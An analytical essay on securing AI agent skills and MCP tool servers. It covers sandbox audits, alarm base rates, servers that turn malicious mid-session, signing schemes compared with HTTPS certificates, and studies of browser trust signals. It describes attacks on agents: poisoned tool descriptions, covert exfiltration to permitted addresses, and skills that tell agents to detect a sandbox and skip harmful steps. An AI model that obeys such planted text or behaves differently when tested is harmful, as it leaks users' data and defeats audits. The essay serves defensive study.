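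The mock calls may also be easy to recognise because, according to the paper, each one reaches the server with a flag that marks it as a mock. If a malicious server can read the flag, it can hold back its attack until the real calls begin. The guard would then have to stop it, and the guard works only for servers on the user's own machine.

### How many alarms would be right

The share of alarms that are right depends on how rare malicious components are as well as on the quality of the test. If *b* is the share of components that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the test catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

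share of alarms that are right = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The table applies SkillDetonate's 87% detection rate and 2% false-positive rate to two of the marketplace counts given earlier. The middle row covers the case where a low-compute pattern search has first narrowed the skills to the 4,287 candidates that Liu, Chen and colleagues picked out.

| Skills tested | Malicious | Harmless | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
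|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 157 | 98,223 | 137 | 1,964 | 6.5% |
| Only the 4,287 suspicious ones | 157 | 4,130 | 137 | 83 | 62% |
| All 2,857 on ClawHub during ClawHavoc | 341 | 2,516 | 297 | 50 | 86% |

With the same test, about one in fifteen flagged skills would be malicious on the first two sites, compared with six in seven on ClawHub. If a marketplace automatically blocked flagged skills during a campaign like ClawHavoc, it would wrongly block about 50. In normal times, the same policy would block nearly 2,000 harmless skills to stop 137 malicious ones.

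These estimates are rough. The 157 is a minimum, and adding the 80 or so attacks that the study probably missed would raise the 6.5% to about 9.5%. SkillDetonate's detection rate was also measured on real malicious skills, while its false-positive rate comes from harmless skills in a laboratory benchmark. Three false alarms in 150 is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere between 0.7% and 5.7%. Across that range, the share of alarms on the first two sites that are correct falls from about 17% to 2%.

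The 62% in the middle row is probably too high, because skills picked for looking suspicious are more likely to set off a behavioural alarm. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' own sandbox, only 21% of the candidates whose behaviour warranted review were malicious. The filter would still save a good deal of time. At 153 seconds per skill, one machine would need 174 days to test all 98,380 skills, but less than eight days to test only the candidates.

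For automatic blocking, a low false-positive rate can matter more than a high detection rate. In *MalSkillBench*'s comparison, VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 of 4,000 harmless ones. At those rates, it would find 34 of the 157 malicious skills on the first two sites and raise about 98 false alarms, so 26% of its alarms would be correct. It would miss most of the malicious skills, but a marketplace could check all 132 alarms by hand in a few days.

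### Behaviour after the test

Every sandbox test observes a component for a short period under particular conditions. The component may do harm only on a certain date, on a machine with something worth stealing, or after its hundredth call. Ji and colleagues point out that a skill can also tell the agent to check whether it is in a sandbox and, if so, to skip the harmful steps. They suggest more realistic sandboxes, repeated runs with different prompts and an agent trained to carry out every instruction, but do not expect these to solve the problem completely.

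Accurate test results can also become outdated when a component changes. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the email server postmark-mcp had fifteen clean versions before the one that stole messages. An audit of any of those fifteen would have correctly found no theft.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues built servers that turn harmful partway through a task. Each server returns correct results for a set number of calls, then begins to alter them without changing its tool descriptions. It might return data on the wrong company, change "in stock" to "out of stock", make figures gradually less accurate, or try to extract secrets. The benchmark has 360 tasks covering finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories.

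Across six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the attack succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which the agent received an altered result. Returning nothing useful was the most effective method, and it worked at least 94% of the time with every model because the agent could not supply the missing data. Swapping in real data about the wrong subject worked in 90.6% of cases. An abrupt attempt to steal secrets from the user's machine worked in at most 11.4% of cases with any model, but a slower version that spread the theft over several calls worked in 54.8% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8.

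The researchers argue that the server's initial honesty leads the agent to trust its later false answers. But the agent has no independent way to check a share price, so it might have accepted false prices from the start. The researchers report no results for a server that lies from the first call, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Their proposed defence, SHIELD, uses the honest phase as a standard of comparison. It sits between agent and server and learns what normal replies look like, such as which fields they contain and how much the numbers vary. Later replies go through three checks:

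- a quick search for missing or emptied fields
- a statistical comparison with earlier replies
- a language model's judgement of whether the reply is plausible

SHIELD blocks replies that look sufficiently abnormal. An attacker whose server sends false replies from the start risks failing an audit before installation, but waiting until later gives SHIELD a record of honest replies to compare the false ones against.

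SHIELD reduced the attack success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%. It worked best for web browsing, where the rate fell from 70.6% to 26.8%. It barely helped with code repositories, where replies are long and varied and the rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Attacks that returned data about the wrong subject still succeeded in 74.0% of cases, because nothing in the reply looks abnormal. An attacker might also stay below the threshold by changing the figures slowly.

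SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest replies, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues call low. But that rate applies to each call, and the test sessions allowed up to 15 calls. If the errors were independent, an honest server called 15 times would have about a 70% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

### Limiting what a component can do

Unlike a test before installation, runtime enforcement doesn't have to predict whether a component will cause harm. The low share of malicious components doesn't weaken it either, because the same limits apply to every tool, malicious or not.

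Each kind of limit leaves some routes open:

| Limit | What it would stop | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approved network addresses | The tool sending the keys to an unlisted server | The keys going to a listed address, such as a forecast service run by the thief |
| Separate permissions for each component | The tool's program opening the keys file | A poisoned description that leads the agent to open the file itself |
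| A check on every call | The agent opening or sending a file without permission | Harmful content in an action that the rules allow |
| Information-flow control | Data from the keys file leaving for an unapproved address | A false forecast |

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. SkillDetonate's markers do this during a test. In live use, the host can't replace secrets with markers, because a legitimate tool needs its real access key. The host would have to handle the real key and keep it from going anywhere except the forecast service.

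The altered presentation skill described earlier shows how an attacker can get round a restriction on network addresses. The restriction in Claude's web interface blocked the upload but not the link the researchers tried next, because it didn't apply to connections made by the user's browser, only to those made by the agent.

MCPShield reports some measurements of what such limits add. In one set of ten servers, the mock calls caught between 38% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the model, and the guard stopped the rest. In the set of servers that turned harmful after approval, the mock calls caught between 2% and 55%, the guard caught another 35% to 58%, and the later comparison of behaviour caught up to 27% more. The guard's share includes cases where a language model judged the recorded actions suspicious, so these results do not isolate the effect of fixed limits.

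A skill is harder to limit than a local server. The operating system can confine a local server as a separate program, but for a skill, the host has to limit the agent while the skill is in use. When the agent has loaded several skills, it may be unclear which one led to an action and therefore which permissions the host should apply.

### Fewer approvals for verified skills

Strict limits are inconvenient if a person has to approve every exception. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes to reduce the number of requests by linking approval to how thoroughly someone has checked the skill. The paper separates actions the host can undo, such as a file edit it has saved in a buffer, from irreversible ones, such as sending an email or making a payment. A person's approval is needed only for irreversible actions, under these rules:

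| Verification level | What the level requires | When the host consults a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of permitted actions | Before irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | As for declared skills |
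| Formal | A tool has produced a proof that the skill stays within its list | As for declared skills |

For tested and formally verified skills, the host also compares its log with what has changed and stops the session if they don't match. The host fixes every skill's level before the session starts, and the agent can't raise it. An edited skill needs a new check before the next session.

The paper's author, Alfredo Metere, works at Enclawed, whose framework was the test system. In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison of the log with the changes made no mistakes. This result is less impressive because Metere had inserted the kinds of fault that the comparison is designed to detect, such as a file changed without approval.

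A second test is closer to real use. Models from ten families wrote 9,724 requests, about half of them intended as attacks. An unprotected system blocked none of the attacks. The framework caught 76.3% with no false positives, and adding a monitor of the agent's behaviour raised this to 80.2%, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Metere attributes the misses to requests that contained no real attack. If so, the detection rate partly measures how well the models wrote attacks, and is a poor guide to how many real attacks the framework would stop.

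The comparison also covers only the action and its target. If a user approves a change to a file and the agent writes something false in it, the log and the change still match. The comparison cannot reveal data that the agent reads and sends out by a hidden route. Metere therefore recommends separate controls on content and outgoing data.

Under this scheme, unverified skills are more burdensome to use than verified ones because they trigger an approval request before every irreversible action. Metere expects people to approve these requests without reading them when there are too many. In an unattended deployment, the host can apply a written policy that the agent has no access to, or refuse everything that needs approval. Refusal is safe, but it also stops legitimate work that the policy's author did not foresee.

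### Who writes the limits

Advocates of auditing can reply that how well limits protect users depends on which permissions they allow. If publishers write their own permission lists, a malicious publisher can request access to every file and any network address, and the host will then allow the theft. Someone has to decide which permissions a weather tool should have, and that requires some kind of audit.

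This is a fair objection, but checking a list of permissions is easier than predicting behaviour. A reviewer can see that a weather tool doesn't need cloud keys without finding the hidden code that would steal them. SkillSentry also uses a skill's stated task to work out what the skill needs, and the skill can't widen those bounds by requesting more. A host could similarly give a component the permissions typical of its kind and require a review for anything further.

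Short permission lists work less well for tools with broad jobs. A backup skill has to read most of the user's files and send them elsewhere, so the permissions it needs would also let it steal those files. For such tools, the most important limit is where the data can be sent, and users may have to set that themselves.

A permission list also helps the host check later versions. If an update to the weather tool requests access to a credentials file, the host can block it until someone has reviewed it. This check doesn't catch an update that only falsifies the forecast, because the permissions stay the same.

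## How far the comparison with HTTPS certificates holds

Several proposals would copy HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages, to protect people who install agent components. A website needs a certificate to use HTTPS, and from the 1990s browsers marked such sites with a padlock. The comparison works well for impersonation and tampering but badly for a tool that its real publisher built to steal.

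### What a certificate proves

An HTTPS certificate is a signed file that links a domain name, such as bank.example, to a cryptographic key. Certificate authorities are the organisations that issue and sign these files. The usual process has five steps:

1. The site's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and sends the public one to an authority.
2. The authority sets a test that only someone in control of bank.example can pass, such as putting a particular file on the site or a particular record in the domain's public settings.
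3. If the operator passes, the authority signs the certificate.
4. When a browser connects, the site presents the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The browser checks the domain name, the expiry date and the signature. It accepts only authorities that trace back to its root list, a built-in list of those its maker trusts.
5. The browser and the site encrypt the connection, so nobody in between can read the traffic or alter it unnoticed.

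The user then knows that she is connected to whoever controls bank.example, but not whether that person is honest or whether the domain belongs to her bank. A thief who registers bank-login.example controls that domain, so he can get a valid certificate for it within minutes.

Checking more about the operator's identity doesn't remove this problem. For a higher price, certificate authorities verified a company's legal name, which browsers displayed beside the address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained one of these certificates, so browsers displayed the same name for his site as for the payments company. The authority had issued the certificate correctly, because he did own a company of that name. Chrome and Firefox removed company names from the address bar in 2019.

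An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, for example after someone steals the private key, but telling browsers is difficult. For years, a browser that couldn't reach the authority to check a certificate usually accepted it anyway, because refusing would have broken many sites whenever an authority's server failed. Browser makers now send out lists of revoked certificates. The industry is also shortening the maximum lifetime of certificates so that bad ones expire sooner. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to reach 47 in 2029.

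The system also depends on the authorities' own security. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that the Google certificate had exposed users at about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, to interception. Any authority on the root lists could vouch for any domain, so one break-in endangered people who had never heard of DigiNotar. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it was bankrupt within a month. Because of the removal, its honest customers, including Dutch government sites, also urgently needed new certificates.

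Public certificate logs were the main fix for falsely issued certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has required certificate authorities to record new certificates in logs that anyone can search. The owner of a domain can use the logs to find a certificate she never requested, though they don't prevent an authority from issuing one.

### The case for copying it

Phan's proposal for skills copies the HTTPS certificate system most directly. A skill's metadata would gain an origin field with the web address of a marketplace that vouches for it. Before loading the skill, the host would check with that marketplace that the skill is on record, that the author matches, and that the files have the right hash (a digital fingerprint). Because an attacker could set up a marketplace that approves everything, the host would accept answers only from marketplaces on a maintained list, which corresponds to a browser's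 root list.

A verified skill would load silently, while a failed check or a missing origin would produce a graded warning that the user could override. In unattended deployments, the host would refuse unverified skills by default.

For tool servers, *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing the credentials of clients and servers, every message between them, and every tool definition. The client would store a hash of each definition to detect changes to a tool's description. Each connection would have one of five trust levels. At the fourth, an authority has confirmed that the server's operator controls its web address, much as for an HTTPS certificate. The fifth adds immediate revocation checks and a security audit by the authority. *MCPS* is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards and has not endorsed it. Sharif has since revised the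 draft.

CyberSecAI's *MCPS*, the software that accompanies the draft, has the slogan "MCP is HTTP. MCPS is HTTPS." This overstates what MCP lacks because, as the draft points out, tool servers reached over the web already use the encryption behind HTTPS. The thief's remote weather server would have a valid, ordinary certificate.

The official MCP Registry already checks publishers' identity, using nearly the same tests as certificate authorities. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a publisher who wants a name beginning with com.example must add a DNS record to example.com or host a file there. Publishers can instead use a name tied to a GitHub account. To use an organisation's name, the publisher must now be an owner of the organisation's GitHub account. Previously, ordinary members could also publish under that name, so any employee in the account could have overwritten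 the company's official server.

NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers every file in the skill's folder, including scripts, so a strict check fails if anyone changes or adds a file.

Unlike a behavioural audit, the signature check in all these schemes takes a program a fraction of a second, and no wording in a skill can change the result. The check doesn't depend on how rare malicious skills are, so a marketplace wouldn't face thousands of false alarms. It would also have stopped some real attacks, or at least made them harder. With names tied to domains, the publisher who imitated 85 brands, by Liu, Chen and colleagues' count, would have needed a convincing domain for each.

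Phan adds that verified publishers can be traced, so attackers lose an identity each time someone exposes an attack. How much this deters them depends on how easily they can get another. A new domain costs a few dollars, and ClawHub accepted GitHub accounts that were a week old.

Audits need signatures too, to tie each result to the files that the auditor examined.

### Which properties carry over

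The web's protection comes from certificates and browsers together, and the proposals copy mainly the certificates.

| Property | On the web | For agent components |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An authority confirms control of a domain | Carries over, with domains or GitHub accounts |
| Integrity | Nobody can alter the traffic unnoticed | Carries over for files and tool definitions, but not for code on a remote server |
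| Revocation | Browsers reject revoked certificates | Carries over if hosts keep checking after installation |
| Honest behaviour | Certificates don't cover it | Signatures don't cover it |
| Stability after approval | A site can change at any time under the same certificate | Signatures fix the files, but not remote code or linked pages |
| Isolation | The browser keeps sites apart and away from the user's files | Text from all components shares the model's context |
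| A human reader | A person can see the address and any warning | Often nobody is watching |

Signing can protect integrity as HTTPS does, but only if users check the signatures properly. NVIDIA calls its signing a public experiment, and the sample commands in its announcement include an option to ignore unsigned files. With that option, a folder passes the check even if someone has added a script to it after signing. NVIDIA's documentation recommends the strict check for production use.

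The documentation also has users download NVIDIA's certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. An intruder who took over the repository could replace both, and a new user's check would still succeed. Browsers avoid this problem because their list of trusted root certificates comes with the browser rather than from the site.

Revoking a server in the registry does not affect copies already on users' machines. When the registry opened as a preview in September 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project said that maintainers could block a malicious server and then remove it from public view. Under its moderation policy, the project advises users to assume little or no moderation, and it leaves servers with known security flaws in place. A removed server's record remains available with the status "deleted", and marketplaces that copied the record may then drop it.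 Phan's origin check could cover copies on users' machines if the host repeated it every time it loaded a skill.

DigiNotar's failure suggests a further problem with a list of trusted marketplaces. If a marketplace turned out to be careless, the host's maker could remove it from the list, but every honest skill that relied on it would then produce warnings. The larger the marketplace, the harder that decision would be. ClawHub had more than 10,000 skills while it was still distributing malware, and a host that trusted it would have marked many of the ClawHavoc skills as verified. Public logs would help more here, because a company could search them for skills published under its name, and a user could check that a marketplace had shown her the same version as everyone else.

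### Honest signatures on dishonest tools

The designers of these schemes don't claim that a signature shows good behaviour. Sharif states that a malicious operator can validly sign a poisoned tool definition. NVIDIA uses scanning to check whether the content appears safe, and signing to let users check that they received what the reviewers saw. Its reviewers can accept a scanner's findings instead of fixing them, so scanned content may still have unfixed findings.

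People may mistake proof of identity for proof of trustworthiness. In a guest article for VentureBeat, the engineer Nik Kale warns that relying on signatures would "repeat the HTTPS certificate mistake of the early 2000s", by which he means giving strong assurance about identity and none about whether to trust the other party.

Kale is right about the danger, although the certificates did what their designers intended. People misread the padlock as a sign that a site was safe. A marketplace could avoid repeating that mistake with a label such as "published by the owner of example.com", which sounds less impressive than "verified" but is harder to mistake for a safety check.

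Kale's remedy is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the server and makes three checks on every call. It confirms that the tool is the one the agent originally accepted, that the server contacts only the addresses it has declared, and that the reply has the declared form. He puts the added delay at under 10 milliseconds. The address check requires monitoring the server's outgoing connections, so it can't cover a server that runs on the publisher's own computer. He rates the remaining risk from poisoned descriptions as high even with signatures and a proxy.

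*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tests a signed tool that sends stolen data to an address it is allowed to use. The tool reads text from scanned documents and has permission to contact one text-recognition service. In a session of six calls, it handled personnel, board, finance and public documents. Hidden code kept material from earlier calls and added it to a later, permitted request, so a service cleared only for finance documents also received personnel files.

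The signature was valid throughout because it covered the hidden code too. The researchers also ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and addresses a server can reach. With its network controls on, it blocked every attempt to send data to an unlisted address. It stopped no leaks to the permitted address in any of its seven configurations. There were only three trials per configuration, but the failure comes from the design, because a rule about addresses doesn't check what a request contains. Among 91 further variants of the attack, a list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that used an outside address and none of the 20 that used a permitted one.

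Aun and colleagues propose limiting the data that the code can access. For each call, their system starts fresh copies of the tool from a process that has never held user data. Each copy receives only the items allowed to reach its destination, and the system discards the copy afterwards. The hidden code still runs but has nothing forbidden to send. The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, whereas the other arrangements they tried leaked data in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Most calls needed a single copy and took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

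This goes further than a signature or a list of addresses, and it works without anyone judging the publisher. But someone has to label the user's data and decide which destinations may see each label. The prototype covers servers written in Python that run on the user's own Linux machine. It doesn't address harms other than disclosure, such as a false forecast.

### Stability and isolation

An HTTPS certificate isn't expected to guarantee that a website's contents stay the same, since a news site changes every few minutes. Web users can tolerate this because a page that turns malicious still can't normally open files on their computers. The browser runs each page's code in a sandbox and prevents sites on different domains from reading each other's data. A reliable domain name therefore directly protects users, for example by letting the browser keep their bank login details from other sites.

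Agent hosts usually put no boundary between the texts they load, even when they know for certain who wrote each one. A verified identity would protect users much more if hosts attached permissions to it, for example by letting text from a weather publisher influence only calls to that publisher's tools. This is difficult to enforce because the model reads all the text together.

Some schemes do more than HTTPS to guard against change after approval. Docker, whose software packages programs to run in isolation, has a catalogue of tool servers that pins each one to an exact state of its source code. Pinning defends against such changes in local servers. For remote servers, *MCPS* can detect only a changed tool description.

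### What moved the web to HTTPS

Phan also uses the web's history to predict that publishers will adopt signing. Phan argues that Chrome's increasingly visible "Not Secure" labels made HTTPS nearly universal in five years without blocking a page, because site owners found the label embarrassing, and expects the same pressure to lead skill authors to verified marketplaces.

The labels came late in a longer series of changes:

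| Date | Change | Pressure on site owners |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search engine began to rank HTTPS sites slightly higher | Reward |
| September 2014 | Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, gave all its customers free HTTPS | Lower cost |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, began to offer everyone free certificates with automatic renewal | Lower cost |
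| 2015–2016 | Chrome restricted features such as the camera and location to HTTPS sites, and browsers supported a faster version of the web protocol only over encrypted connections | Loss of features |
| January 2017 | Chrome labelled unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers | Warning |
| July 2018 | Chrome labelled all unencrypted pages | Warning |

According to Mozilla's measurements, published by Let's Encrypt, the encrypted share of page loads in Firefox rose from 46% to 67% during 2017. Two-thirds of page loads were therefore encrypted before Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page in 2018 (Phan incorrectly gives 2019). Google's figures for Chrome show a rise from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, depending on the operating system.

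Warnings may still have contributed to the growth. Google had announced its plans for the labels in 2016, so some owners may have acted in advance, and the last stretch of growth came after July 2018. But the changes overlap too much to separate their effects, so we can't conclude that visibility alone was responsible. A warning can only persuade owners to adopt something they can afford, and before Let's Encrypt, a small site often had to pay for a certificate each year and install it by hand.

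Phan's example of Sigstore supports this reading. Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software, modelled on Let's Encrypt. More than 3,800 projects adopted it during its trial period on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Phan concludes that signing has to be effortless for authors and checking automatic for users. Skill marketplaces could also offer free signing and rank signed skills higher, and hosts could allow only signed skills to access email or the terminal.

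Google has also moved beyond labels. In October 2025 it announced that Chrome would by default ask the user for permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS. The change is due to start with version 154, scheduled for October 2026. The user can still continue, but has to choose before the page loads. One of Google's reasons was that a label appears only after the browser has made the unsafe connection. Agent hosts have the same problem, because the model may already have read a malicious tool's description by the time a label appears beside the tool.

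### Who seeks a mark of trust

Free certificates helped criminals as well as ordinary sites. PhishLabs, a security company, found HTTPS on 49% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2018 and on 84% in the last quarter of 2020. Let's Encrypt had argued in 2015 that certificate authorities were poorly placed to police what sites contain, because they see a domain name and not the pages later published there. That is a reasonable division of work, but it leaves others to detect fraud, and browsers rely on separate lists of dangerous sites to do so.

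A rough calculation suggests that the padlock was then weak evidence that a site was honest. Suppose that 95% of honest sites and 84% of phishing sites have it. Seeing the padlock multiplies the odds that a site is a phishing site by 0.84/0.95, or about 0.88, a reduction of 12%. A missing padlock multiplies them by 0.16/0.05, or 3.2. These results are only illustrative, because the 95% comes from page loads and the 84% from a count of sites. When nearly everyone has a mark, its absence is more informative than its presence. Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral settings icon in 2023, partly because people took it as a sign that a site was trustworthy.

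Sites with a trust mark can be less trustworthy than sites without one. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman checked lists of websites that had bought privacy seals against results from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for harmful downloads and unwanted email. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known provider, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites tested. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

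Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. The seal was easy to obtain and was worth most to sites that visitors had some reason to doubt, while established companies could do without it. Similarly, a malicious publisher of a weather tool would gain more from a badge than a national weather service would. Stricter entry requirements can reverse the effect, as with BBBOnLine, a competitor whose sealed sites were slightly more trustworthy than average. Providers also have to keep checking sites after awarding a seal. In 2014 TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised.

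### A high score with a failed audit

Some designers try to avoid the weakness of a single mark by combining several kinds of evidence. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents SkillFortify, a tool that gives each skill a trust score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of four signals:

*T* = 0.3*p* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c* + 0.2*h*

Here *p* is provenance, *b* is behaviour judged from the skill's files, *c* is community use and reviews, and *h* is the skill's past security record. Each signal also runs from 0 to 1, and a behaviour score of 0 means the analysis found a critical violation.

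Suppose a respected publisher's account falls into an attacker's hands, and the next version of a popular skill steals credentials. Provenance, community and history are still perfect, and the analysis detects the theft. The score is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7.

A score from 0.5 up to 0.75 earns the level "community verified", which Bhardwaj describes as including a pass in basic behavioural analysis. Bhardwaj suggests that companies could require this level for every skill they use, and this skill would meet the requirement even though it failed that analysis. With a behaviour score of only 0.17, its total would exceed 0.75 and it would count as "formally verified".

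The tool also reports the violation, so someone who reads the whole report would learn of it, but a marketplace that showed only the score would hide the most important finding.

Averaging is the wrong rule here, because good evidence about a publisher can't make up for direct evidence of theft. If the score were the lowest of the four signals, this skill would get 0. Bhardwaj already uses a similar rule for dependencies (the other skills that a skill relies on), multiplying a skill's own score by the lowest score among them. Bhardwaj also proves that, with the average, better evidence never reduces a score, and this would remain true if the tool used the lowest signal instead.

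Scores also decline with age, because neglected software accumulates flaws. By default, they halve after about 69 days without an update. A skill with a perfect score would lose the top level after 29 days, even if it were a short text that needed no changes. This rewards frequent updates, but each update could introduce harmful behaviour.

### Closer comparisons than websites

A website runs in a sandbox and the user visits it only temporarily, whereas a skill or tool server stays installed and often has access to the user's files and accounts. Other kinds of add-on may therefore be a better comparison than websites.

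Package registries such as npm and PyPI distribute strangers' code to people who run it with their own permissions, and attackers there imitate popular names, as they do with skills. Even a genuine publisher can distribute harmful code through a registry. Phan reports that on 31 March 2026, malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, were available on npm for about three hours. Anyone who installed Anthropic's Claude Code through npm in that time may also have received a program that gave an attacker remote access. Anthropic was the genuine publisher, but its tool automatically pulled in other people's code. Aun and colleagues cite the backdoor in XZ, a compression tool for Linux, where the project's own maintainer signed the releases that contained the harmful code.

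App stores combine more kinds of protection. Apple confirms a developer's identity, reviews each app and update before publication, and makes the phone restrict what the app can reach. A marketplace for components would need host makers to cooperate to do the same, because it usually doesn't control the software that runs the agent. Phan sees the video-game store Steam as evidence that users willingly accept a verified channel if it is also the most convenient one. But Steam's customers choose it mainly for its games and service, so its success is weak evidence that its checks stop malware.

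Browser extensions are probably the closest match to agent skills and tool servers. Small publishers write many of them, they work inside pages where the user has logged in, and they update automatically. If an update asks for significant new permissions, Chrome switches off the extension until the user agrees to them. A similar rule for agent tools would catch a weather tool whose update requested access to credentials.

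It wouldn't catch an update that misuses permissions the user has already granted. In December 2024 attackers tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into giving them access to its Chrome Web Store account and published a malicious version of its extension, which had about 400,000 users. The publisher's account was genuine, Google's review approved the update, and browsers installed it automatically for about a day.

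Even browser extensions differ from components in that a browser doesn't read an extension's description and act on it, as an agent does with a tool's.

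## How people responded to browser trust signals

A trust signal protects users only if it changes what they do. For about twenty years, researchers have tested whether browser signals do this, and the results depend heavily on the kind of signal. In one experiment, all 63 bank customers entered their passwords even though the padlock had disappeared, but nearly half of those who later saw a full-page warning stopped.

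Researchers can test separately whether people notice a sign that a site is safe, whether they notice when that sign is missing, and whether they obey a warning that interrupts them. Noticing a missing sign matters most for the weather tool, because a badge on honest tools protects the developer from a thief only if she notices that his tool doesn't have one.

### Looking for a sign of safety

In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) showed 22 university students and staff 19 websites, 7 real and 12 fake, and asked them to identify which were real. Participants used Firefox, which displayed a padlock and a yellow address bar on encrypted pages.

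Five of the 22 participants judged a site only by its content, such as the logos and layout, and never looked at the address or the padlock. Another eight read the address but ignored every sign of encryption. Some participants trusted a padlock more when it was inside the page, where any site can put one, than when the browser displayed it.

The most successful fake copied the website of Bank of the West, at an address with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, including a customer of the bank who had expert knowledge of security and used all the browser's indicators. Six participants clicked on the fake's seal from Verisign, a certificate authority. The seal opened a genuine Verisign page that vouched for the real bank, and only someone who compared the two addresses would have detected the fake. A malicious publisher could paste a picture of a badge into a skill's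 description in the same way.

In the paper's site-by-site results, participants recognised 53% of the fake sites and accepted 75% of the real ones. Only five participants accepted a genuine page from the broker E*Trade. The page was encrypted, but it had no graphics and used another company's web address.

Nine years later, browsers had new indicators and phishing was better known. Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson ran a similar test with eye tracking (*Why phishing still works*, 2015), and their participants also detected 53% of the fake sites. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two studies used different sites, but the result gives no sign that the new indicators had helped.

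Participants in both studies were asked to look for fakes, so the results measure what people can detect when they try. They can't show how often people look for fakes during everyday tasks such as paying a bill.

### When the sign is missing

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one bank to do five tasks on its website, such as looking up a balance, but concealed what they were testing. Of these, 28 used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with a test account, and the researchers told 20 of them in their instructions that he worried about the safety of his password.

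Software on the laptop changed what the browser displayed, while the real connection stayed encrypted. Over three log-ins, participants met three increasingly obvious clues:

1. The padlock and the "https" in the address disappeared.
2. A maintenance notice replaced the picture that each customer had chosen for recognising the bank's site. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it.
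3. A full-page warning, which recommended leaving, replaced the password page.

The table gives the number who entered the password anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers left out people whose behaviour they couldn't confirm.

| Clue | Using their own account | Playing a role |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" missing | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 |
| Chosen picture missing | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 |
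| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 |

None of the 63 participants reacted to the missing padlock, but with a sample of this size, that result is still compatible with nearly 5% of similar customers reacting. Ignorance of the signs doesn't fully explain the result, because three participants who had logged in without them mentioned the padlock or "https" afterwards, when explaining how they had responded to another clue.

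People who used their own accounts were more careful than the role-players. The difference was statistically significant when they were compared with both role-playing groups combined, but not when they were compared with only the role-players who had no security instructions. Role-play therefore probably makes people look more careless than they are. Telling role-players to worry about security had no measurable benefit, and 12 of the 17 who were told to do so continued past the warning.

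*Commentary on new usable security research* argues that the experiment overstated how often people ignore trust signals in real life. Even people with their own money at stake may behave differently in a study, for example because a researcher has asked them to finish a task on a university's laptop. This is a reasonable objection to the percentages for the picture and the warning, but the setting alone seems less likely to explain why nobody reacted to the padlock.

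*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment on extended-validation certificates, the expensive kind that put a verified company name beside the address. For two weeks in January 2019, Google's Chrome hid the name from a random 1% of users of its standard version, and the researchers compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of installations. Both groups still saw the padlock, so the experiment tested only the name.

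| Behaviour on sites with a verified company name | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Site-information panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

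Only the last difference was larger than chance would explain. People clicked on the name, perhaps out of curiosity or by accident because it was a large target, but the name didn't change what they did on the site.

One of the 20 most visited of these sites may be an exception. It received 14.3 visits per user with the name hidden and 18.6 with it shown, a difference that remained significant after a strict statistical correction. However, the visit counts didn't account for differences in how much people browsed, so this may not mean that customers noticed the name was gone.

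Field data shows what people do on their own computers, with their own accounts, but not why they do it. For example, the researchers couldn't tell from Chrome's data whether some users who weren't shown the name had entered a throwaway password. The sites were real, so the experiment simulated only a perfect copy of a site at an address that looked right. All the researchers worked at Google.

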